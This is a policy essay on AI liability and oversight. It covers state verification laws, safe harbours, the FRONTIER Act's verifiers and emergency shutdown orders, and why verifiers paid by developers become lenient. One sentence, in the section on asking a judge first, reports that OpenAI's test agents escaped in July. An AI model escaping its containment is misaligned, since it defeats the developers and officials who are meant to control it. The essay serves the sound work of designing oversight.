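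California's IVOs have a much smaller role than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The law requires the agency to set criteria for choosing auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. It defines the relevant audits as checks on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is closer to what Hadfield and Clark call management-based regulation, in which companies assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. Hadfield and Clark intended regulatory markets to go beyond this approach.

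*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and gives 1 January as its effective date. The final text doesn't require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California, and ignoring a standard does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Unlike Connecticut's act, the California law doesn't exclude such evidence from cases the state brings.

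### The case for a safe harbour, and the victims who would pay for it

Both states therefore chose a much weaker incentive than the one Ball recommends. His case for stronger protection begins with the weaknesses of American tort law. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so they create few precedents. When cases go to trial, courts can award very different sums for similar harms. Most estimates suggest that only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and others to get insurance.

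Ball also compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, even though the fraudster used its network. He argues that AI will have even more uses, and that it is hard to think of a misuse that the maker of a human-level intelligence could not have foreseen. If developers had to pay for all the harm people did with AI, they would be paying for the harms of civilisation as a whole.

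The comparison has limits. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Binding public rules replaced some of their customers' rights to sue, whereas his scheme would replace such rights with a private standard that developers could choose to follow. AI developers can also do more than a phone company to prevent misuse, and Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring model use for signs of illicit requests. Foreseeing misuse doesn't by itself make a developer negligent, since a developer that took reasonable precautions should win. A jury might misjudge those precautions, but that is a narrower problem than unlimited liability.

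A safe harbour also requires legislators to take away people's right to sue certified developers before anyone knows whether the new standard works. Suppose criminals use AI to attack 100 hospitals a year, and 20 of those hospitals would win compensation from developers. A certification scheme that prevented 40 attacks might justify some loss of compensation. If it prevented only five, 95 hospitals would still suffer, and none could recover compensation from a certified developer. They could sue the criminals, but criminals are often hard to find or have no money.

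Lawsuits can also reveal that a standard is failing. They can force a developer to hand over internal documents, and a judge can find that a common practice was careless. Ball praises judge-made law for adapting in this way to harms as they appear. A safe harbour would suspend that process for misuse in the early years, when a new certifier is most likely to have missed something. Audits can find a danger before it hurts anyone, and the public commission could investigate a bad certifier. But the commission would then have to uncover failures without the injured people and lawyers who now help to do so.

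Ball contrasts ordinary lawsuits with the federal vaccine injury programme, which by one estimate passes on about 85% of its money to victims. That programme replaced most lawsuits with another way to compensate injured people. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund. A safe harbour without a fund would save on legal costs only by paying victims nothing.

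In a hypothetical case, criminals use a certified model to break into a hospital, which loses $10 million and then discovers that the developer had ignored warnings about the group. Weaker legal effects of certification would leave the hospital with a claim.

| Effect of the certificate | Where it appears | What happens to the hospital's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for misuse by others | Ball's framework | It fails while the developer's protection lasts |
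| Affirmative defence | First AI version of SB 813 | It fails if the developer proves the model was certified at the time |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Next version of SB 813 | It continues, and the ignored warnings may overcome the presumption |
| Admissible evidence | Connecticut's pilot | It continues, and the developer can't use the certificate if ignoring the warnings was reckless |
| Relevant but not conclusive | California's final law | It continues, and the court weighs the audit against the warnings |

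A rebuttable presumption may change less than its name suggests, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption could still sway a jury in a close case, or stop a victim from relying on the accident alone as evidence of carelessness. A legislature could strengthen it by requiring unusually clear proof to overcome it. In any form, it lets the court consider whether the certifier's tests were good enough. Developers would still face the expense and publicity of a trial, which Ball wanted to avoid, so it may attract fewer companies than a safe harbour would.

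Connecticut's pilot will help show whether companies will join for even less. If they do, legislators will have little reason to take away victims' claims. If they don't, a state could move to a presumption, but only for the risks where an IVO's record shows that verified models cause less harm than others. A few years might be enough to show this for common harms such as fraud. A clean record would prove very little about rare catastrophes, so legislators would have to judge the quality of the tests before reducing anyone's right to sue.

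## Keeping orders, penalties and shutdowns in public hands

Under the Connecticut and California laws, an IVO may conclude that a model is dangerous but can't stop anyone from running it. If the developer carries on and somebody gets hurt, the IVO's findings may come up in a lawsuit. A public backstop is a government power held in reserve for when private oversight fails or a developer ignores it. It works only if an official has the legal right to act and hears about the danger in time.

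The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would provide for both. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as part of a wider plan, the Great American AI Act, which circulated as a discussion draft in June.

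### Who does what under the FRONTIER Act

The bill sorts developers by size. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. Very large developers must also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework is good enough.

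| Task | Developer | IVO | Commerce Department | Attorneys general and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Chooses risk thresholds for its own framework | Proposes how to measure "acceptable" mitigation | The Under Secretary approves or rejects the IVO's plan | None |
| Writing technical rules | Writes the framework | Chooses tests and methods | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments | None |
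| Checking compliance | Opens its records, staff and systems to the IVO | Assesses the developer at least every six months | The Under Secretary can demand extra assessments | The Attorney General can see unredacted reports |
| Judging disputes | Answers the IVO's findings | Gives an opinion on the answer | The Secretary holds a hearing on a provisional order | Courts review final orders |
| Imposing sanctions | None | Can refer violations to attorneys general | The Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's licence | Attorneys general sue, and courts impose penalties |
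| Stopping an activity in an emergency | Can halt its own model | Must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary | The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model | The Attorney General enforces the order in court |

Private bodies would do most of the technical work, and only public officials and courts could compel a developer. The division is less clear in the first row. Congress would set the overall goal, but loosely. A developer's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Under a literal reading of that standard, a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. An IVO could demand a margin of safety. Either way, a private firm would weigh gains that go largely to developers and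 their customers against dangers to everyone else. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that kind of choice.

### An ordinary assessment

Larkfield is an invented developer large enough to need an IVO. On 1 March the IVO sends it an assessment, which finds that Larkfield doesn't adequately check who uses its newest model for hacking and recommends verifying customers' identities. The IVO must send the report to the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield can't withhold it.

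Larkfield has 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, 30 days after the assessment arrived, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's main findings and opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

The next assessment is due within six months. If the IVO learns something before then that overturns its earlier findings, it must submit a supplemental report within seven days. Larkfield's response and the IVO's opinion on that response must reach the Under Secretary within another 21 days.

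The IVO requirements would not start soon, though the emergency powers have no such delay. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO from the date the first one with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law in January 2027 and everyone used the full time allowed, Larkfield might not need an IVO until the middle of 2028. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

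### An emergency order

On 10 May, Larkfield's IVO decides that a new version of the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can act without a referral, and might learn of the danger first from an intelligence agency or from Larkfield. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

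The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The order can cover training, release or the company's internal use of the model, and can be limited to certain users. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. If Larkfield receives the order on 14 May, it takes effect at once and expires after 45 days, on 28 June.

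Larkfield has ten days to request a hearing. If it requests one on 24 May, the Secretary must decide by 23 June. At the hearing, the department must give Larkfield all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That would have helped Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence for the order against its models in June 2026. But the Secretary can pick the hearing officer, and so is in effect reviewing their own decision.

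A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts. If the final order comes on 25 June, it expires on 23 September unless the Secretary renews it. Every order must state the conditions for release, and the Secretary must lift the order early if Larkfield meets them or the danger passes.

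Larkfield can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which has ten days to set a schedule. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This test is lenient toward the government because the judge reviews whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds and doesn't make a new decision about whether the model is dangerous.

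The deadlines could cause problems for the government too. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. In Larkfield's case, the provisional order expires five days after the last date for the hearing decision. If officials haven't issued a final order by then, they can't restrict the model again until the facts materially change, even if it is as dangerous as before. The ban on a second provisional order prevents a Secretary from issuing one 45-day order after another without ever making a proper finding. A short extension that only a judge could grant would prevent the same abuse without letting a dangerous model back online because officials missed a deadline.

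### The two scales of penalties

A very large developer that breaks its duties towards its IVO faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The same maximum applies to breaches of the reporting and framework rules. The US Attorney General can sue for the penalty, as can any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the relevant reports.

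Disobeying an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or directs others to, can also be fined up to $1 million per violation and imprisoned for up to ten years.

The smallest company in the top tier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million daily penalty would take more than a fifth of it. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same penalty would take less than 1%. Even at $10 million a day, defying an order for 45 days would cost that developer $450 million out of about $6.2 billion in revenue over the period. For a company that size, prison and injunctions are more serious threats than fines. A court must grant an injunction if the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to.

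### A developer that ignores its IVO

Suppose that in March Larkfield tells its IVO that identity checks are unnecessary and that it will do nothing. The IVO replies that this is inadequate, and Larkfield duly passes that opinion on to the Under Secretary. If the danger isn't imminent, Larkfield has probably broken no law.

Section 5(p) of the FRONTIER Act penalises developers that violate listed subsections. One of these, 5(g), requires Larkfield to describe the actions it has taken or intends to take in response to a recommendation, but doesn't require it to take any. A government lawyer could argue that "nothing" isn't a description of actions, but Larkfield could avoid that argument by describing something trivial. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, but only to make Larkfield comply with the section, which doesn't require it to carry out the recommendation. Larkfield would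 risk more by lying about its plans than by openly refusing, because the penalties cover material misrepresentations. It could be fined for promising checks that it never meant to introduce.

Section 4(a) might close part of the gap. It requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the refusal would be punishable if Larkfield's framework already promised to check identities or to follow the IVO's advice. But Larkfield writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes a justification for any significant change within 30 days. The Under Secretary could try to use the power to set minimum requirements to put such a promise in every framework, and a court might have to decide whether the bill allows that.

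Section 3(c)(4) seems to apply to IVOs rather than developers. It requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This requirement appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and developers don't hold licences.

The drafters evidently expected some developers to refuse recommended fixes. An IVO normally loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, but it can keep the licence if it had recommended an adequate fix and the safeguards fell short because the developer did not carry it out.

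A developer that refused would still face pressure, because insurers, customers and the lawyers of anyone later harmed could read the redacted assessment. But that pressure is weakest on the developers a backstop is meant for.

The Secretary might also treat the refusal as an emergency. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A risk can be present long before any harm is close, and on that reading the Secretary could shut down almost any model with a serious unfixed weakness. If the disaster itself has to be near, the government would have to let Larkfield do nothing until there was little time left to prevent it.

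A corrective order, which the July bill does not provide for, would be a better tool for this case. The Under Secretary could require Larkfield to introduce identity checks, or show that something else works as well, within perhaps 60 days. There would be time for a hearing first, and the model could stay online in the meantime. Officials would then have less reason to stretch the emergency power to cover ordinary disobedience.

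### Who the July bill misses

A company must have both high spending and substantial revenue to count as a large developer, so a start-up that spends $20 billion on AI but has sold almost nothing does not qualify. It needs no framework, auditor or IVO. It must still report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could stop its models, but there would be no outsider in the company to warn of danger. A research company that keeps its strongest model for internal use could be in this position.

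The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing. Those advances are the main reason a lower threshold might become necessary, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover models below the existing thresholds.

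An emergency order covers the developer's original model, modified versions of it, and new models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. But it can't recall copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the power is useful only before release.

Employees may be the first to notice a danger, especially in a company without an IVO. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says more precisely that any member of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but that nothing in the bill protects the job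 of an employee who does. The June draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry and gave them rights they couldn't sign away. Dropping those protections weakens the backstop, because officials can make little use of their stopping power if no one tells them about a danger.

An IVO might also keep quiet to please a client. It could lose its licence for failing to refer an emergency, but the bill's fines apply only to developers. The bill gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Perhaps few organisations would take on the work without some immunity, but with immunity this broad, losing its licence is almost the only consequence an IVO faces.

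The bill could also displace some state safeguards well before their federal replacements took effect. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, independent checks or incident reporting about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. The clause has no delayed start, but the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year after enactment. Postponing the clause until the federal duties begin would prevent this gap and still allow a single national rule.

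### Where the bill stands

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of her FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

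### Asking a judge first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill, saying its wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough.

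Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline of legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. The power to block training matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's escaped test agents did in July. Orders under the FRONTIER Act can also apply to training.

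Other critics want more public power than the July bill offers. LawAI, a think tank, wrote that Congress should not pass the June draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal authorities would be an excellent first step. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. But lawsuits can't replace a power to stop developers, because no developer could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe and many of the victims would be dead.

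Some critics would go further and have government write the safety standards itself, leaving private bodies only to check compliance. This would change what officials have to prove in an emergency. If a public rule prohibited models from completing a certain simulated attack on a power grid, an official could point to the failed test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to argue about benefits, probabilities and the meaning of "imminent", possibly using methods that only the IVO fully understands. But a fixed test could soon become outdated, and a model could pass it and still be dangerous, so the Secretary would need a general power as well.

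American safety law lets some officials act before a judge is involved and requires others to go to a judge first. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected area at once, and the mine operator can contest the order later. An inspector in an ordinary workplace can't close it, so the Labor Department has to ask a federal court, which can issue an order lasting up to five days without first notifying the employer.

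| Power | Who can stop the activity | What they need to show | When a judge or tribunal looks at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Only after a final order, apart from some constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Afterwards |
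| Anthropic's circulated bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Beforehand |
| Mine safety law | An inspector | Imminent danger | Afterwards |
| Workplace safety law | A court, at the Labor Department's request | Danger of death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Beforehand |

Going to court first needn't be slow, since a federal judge can grant a temporary order within hours if the danger is obvious. Less obvious dangers are harder to handle. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model will cause $100 billion of harm within weeks, and stopping it for 45 days would cost $6.2 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so stopping it looks sensible. But a judge who asked whether disaster was more likely than not would refuse. A bill that requires court approval therefore has to specify how likely the harm must be,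 and for harms this large the threshold should be well below 50%.

### Strong powers and the fear of abuse

The case for letting officials act first is that wrongly stopping a model is easier to undo than failing to stop a dangerous one. A mistaken order deprives the developer of revenue and customers of a useful tool, but the government can lift it, whereas nobody can reverse an epidemic or retrieve stolen model weights. Officials may also have less warning than they would with a failing bank or a leaking mine, since a company can copy a model or widen access to it in minutes.

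But an official who can stop a model for 45 days can do a lot of damage to a company without proving anything. A developer might lose its lead to a rival in that time. A Secretary could use the power to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to favour a competitor with better connections, and cite catastrophic risk as the reason. Written findings and expiry dates offer some protection, but the July text has weak points that a dishonest official could exploit.

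The worst problem is the lack of early court review. No court can review a provisional order until a final order exists, except on a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. If the provisional order expires without a final order, the company may never get an ordinary court to consider whether it was justified. The exception seems to cover a challenge to the scheme as a whole, but it isn't clear that it covers a developer who accepts the scheme and claims that one order was punishment for its political speech. Judges are often reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might interpret the exception broadly, but the company would have to persuade a judge to do so while its model was offline.

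The technical check inside government is also weak. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule that official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike every other under secretary of commerce. It traces this to the June draft, which gave similar duties to the director of CAISSI's predecessor, also the Secretary's appointee. The lack of confirmation therefore looks more like an accident of renaming than a power grab, but the effect is the same. Before a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods, which the bill doesn't require. A Secretary could therefore avoid an awkward assessment by not publishing any methods.

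A better arrangement would let the order take effect at once but have a judge review it within about a week. The judge could consider whether officials had shown credible evidence of a serious danger, see classified material in private, and leave the harder technical questions for the final order. A company facing a groundless order would then lose days instead of weeks. The final order could require a published technical assessment by officials whom the Secretary can't easily dismiss. A Secretary could still abuse the power, but would have to justify the order to someone outside the department while it was still in force.

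Officials can also fail by never using the power. A Secretary might hesitate to take a popular product offline, or might be friendly with the company that makes it. Under the July bill, an IVO has to refer an imminent danger within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to answer. Congress must be told about every emergency order within three days, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell it when the Secretary receives a referral and does nothing. State attorneys general who have signed up can receive referrals, but they can't issue emergency orders. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to the congressional committees, would take little work and would show who had decided to leave the model running.

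## Who chooses and pays the private verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses a licensed IVO and pays its fees. The Secretary of Commerce may not hear of a dangerous model unless the IVO reports its own client. In July 2026, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in AI Frontiers that developers would shop around for the most lenient verifier.

Suppose a verifier has four clients, each paying $5 million a year, and finds that one client's new model gives too much help to hackers. Fixing the problem would delay the release by a month and cost the client $100 million. The client could instead switch to a rival verifier whose test the model would pass, and the first verifier would lose a quarter of its income. If the verifier stays quiet, it will probably lose nothing, because most weaknesses never lead to a disaster. It wouldn't have to lie, because testing an AI model involves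 many judgement calls, such as how many attempts to make and what counts as a success, and it could settle the doubtful ones in the client's favour.

Competition makes this worse, because the people who need an accurate verdict aren't the ones buying it. Every verifier might prefer a market in which all of them were strict, but one that is strict alone loses clients. The bill requires only the very largest developers to hire an IVO, so AI verifiers would also have very few clients, and each client would provide a large share of some verifier's income.

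Developers may also want a strict verifier for the sake of their reputation. Ball expects them to value a respected certificate because they want to sell to cautious corporate customers. Product safety testing offers some support for this view, since manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their electrical goods and people still trust its mark. Weil replies that UL's arrangement works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, so customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

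### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the plants with the greatest potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly put 233 into a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

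1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, which the researchers called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more.

Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of doing the measurements properly. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would look plausible without attracting attention.

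Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

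The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for being slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest IVO could likewise have little effect under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't clearly penalise a developer for rejecting the IVO's advice.

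Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without back-checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom. Plants now pay a fixed amount for audits, whereas in the trial the money was raised for the study.

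Smoke is easier to measure than an AI model's ability to help an attacker. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A back-check could catch a verifier that invented its results or stopped after too few attempts, but it would not reveal a bad test if the back-checkers used the same one.

There is some evidence that auditors in Gujarat who were known for accuracy could charge more, but more than a quarter of readings under that system were false passes.

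### Credit ratings before 2008

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms. The big credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, had famous names to protect, so one might expect more from them. Three agencies issue about 98% of American ratings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Since 1970, the companies that issue the debt have paid for the ratings.

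The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Much of their new work was on securities that pooled thousands of home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave many of these securities their top rating, AAA. Starting in July 2007, they downgraded the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk.

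Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, testified that the firm's management had been preoccupied with competing with S&P for market share (Barr 2010, *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P*). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also blamed the drive for market share, along with pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few staff. It added that regulations had made the problem worse by restricting certain institutions to highly rated securities. Banks therefore needed a high rating more than an accurate one. A certificate that protects an AI developer from lawsuits could create a similar demand.

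The crash doesn't prove that the payment system caused the bad ratings. Issuers had been paying for decades without a collapse on this scale, and an honest analyst with a bad model of the housing market would also have been wrong. Two 2011 studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

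The American reforms of 2010 left the payment system largely alone. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that they did little to change the conflict of interest. The Senate had voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to some new securities. The final law instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

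In aircraft certification, the manufacturer may pay the person who checks its design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

The FAA handed over more of the certification work to Boeing's unit as the 737 MAX project went on. The unit started with 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By late 2016 it had 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of the responding employees who did this work saw potential for undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

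Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the new aircraft look as much like the old one as possible. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. The pilots' manual didn't mention new software that could push the MAX's nose down on a signal from a single sensor. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

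Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA did some of the checking itself, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The delegated system had also approved many aircraft with good safety records. Still, an agency with too few experts delegated most of the checking, and then had too few people to supervise it. State officials licensing AI verifiers on existing budgets could easily end up in the same position. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose for this work, but left them on the manufacturers' payroll.

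### Whether the threat of revocation deters leniency

Ball would let developers choose their verifier, and would deter leniency by removing protection from lawsuits for all of a negligent verifier's clients. A developer that picks a lax verifier could therefore lose its own protection because of how the verifier's other clients behave.

The size of that bet depends on how likely revocation is. In an invented example, a lenient regulator saves each developer it oversees $20 million a year, and the legal protection is worth $500 million to each. A developer that cares only about money will choose the lenient regulator if the expected cost of revocation is below $20 million a year.

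| Situation | Yearly chance of revocation | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly cost | Is the lenient regulator still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 2% | $500 million | $10 million | Yes, by $10 million |
| Stronger enforcement | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | No, by $5 million |
| Stronger enforcement, but clients can soon move to another regulator | 5% | $100 million | $5 million | Yes, by $15 million |
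| Every large developer uses the same regulator | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | Yes, by $15 million |

With these numbers, the threat starts to work above 4%. A commission that waited for a disaster would probably stay below that, because even a lax regulator's clients may go decades without one. To make the threat credible, the commission would have to detect leniency through its own investigations. Weil points out that a government with the experts to do that reliably would have much less need for private verifiers.

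The third row of the table shows the drawback of giving careful developers extra time to find a new regulator. If every client gets that time, losing a regulator becomes only an inconvenience, and the threat of it no longer deters anyone. The commission could instead give extra time only to developers that pass a prompt check by a different regulator. Companies that chose the lax regulator because it was lax would then lose protection at once, and careful companies would have little to fear.

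Gujarat already had a rule much like Ball's before the experiment. If the regulator found that an auditor's reports were inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void its reports on other clients. A plant without a valid audit risked closure. Although the rule threatened a severe collective penalty, false reporting was routine. The regulator gave most audits only a cursory review, so auditors and plants had little reason to expect it to discover false reports. This supports the calculation above, though it doesn't show how Ball's rule would work with a well-staffed commission.

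The fourth row is the hardest to fix. Suppose all the large developers use one lax regulator, and an accident exposes it. Revoking its licence would open the whole American frontier industry to lawsuits at once, including companies whose models the government itself uses, so officials would look for a reason not to revoke it. Developers can foresee this, so the lax regulator becomes safer to use as more of them join. Ball intends the penalty to keep companies from crowding into the same lax regulator, but it could encourage this if enough of them did so together.

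Governments have hesitated in similar cases. After 2008 the SEC had the power to withdraw its recognition of Moody's or S&P but never did, although it later suspended S&P for a year from rating one kind of property-backed security. In 2002 a criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned, put Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, out of business and left four large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, a conviction might have left only three. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and dropped the case once the firm had complied with the terms.

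A commission with smaller penalties would be more likely to use them. It could fine a regulator, stop it from taking new clients, or suspend protection only for the developers whose certificates looked doubtful. It could also cap how many of the largest developers one regulator may certify, so that no single revocation would threaten the whole industry. A cap would require enough competent regulators, which may not exist at first.

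### Assigning the verifier and pooling the fees

The alternatives to revocation change who chooses the verifier, who pays it, or what it loses by being lenient.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier? | Who pays it? | What does it lose by being lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Its licence, if officials notice |
| Government assignment with pooled fees | An official or a random draw | A fund that all developers pay into | Future assignments, if back-checks catch it |
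| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Its contract with the insurer, which pays the claims |
| Verifier liability | The developer | The developer | Damages, up to what it owns |

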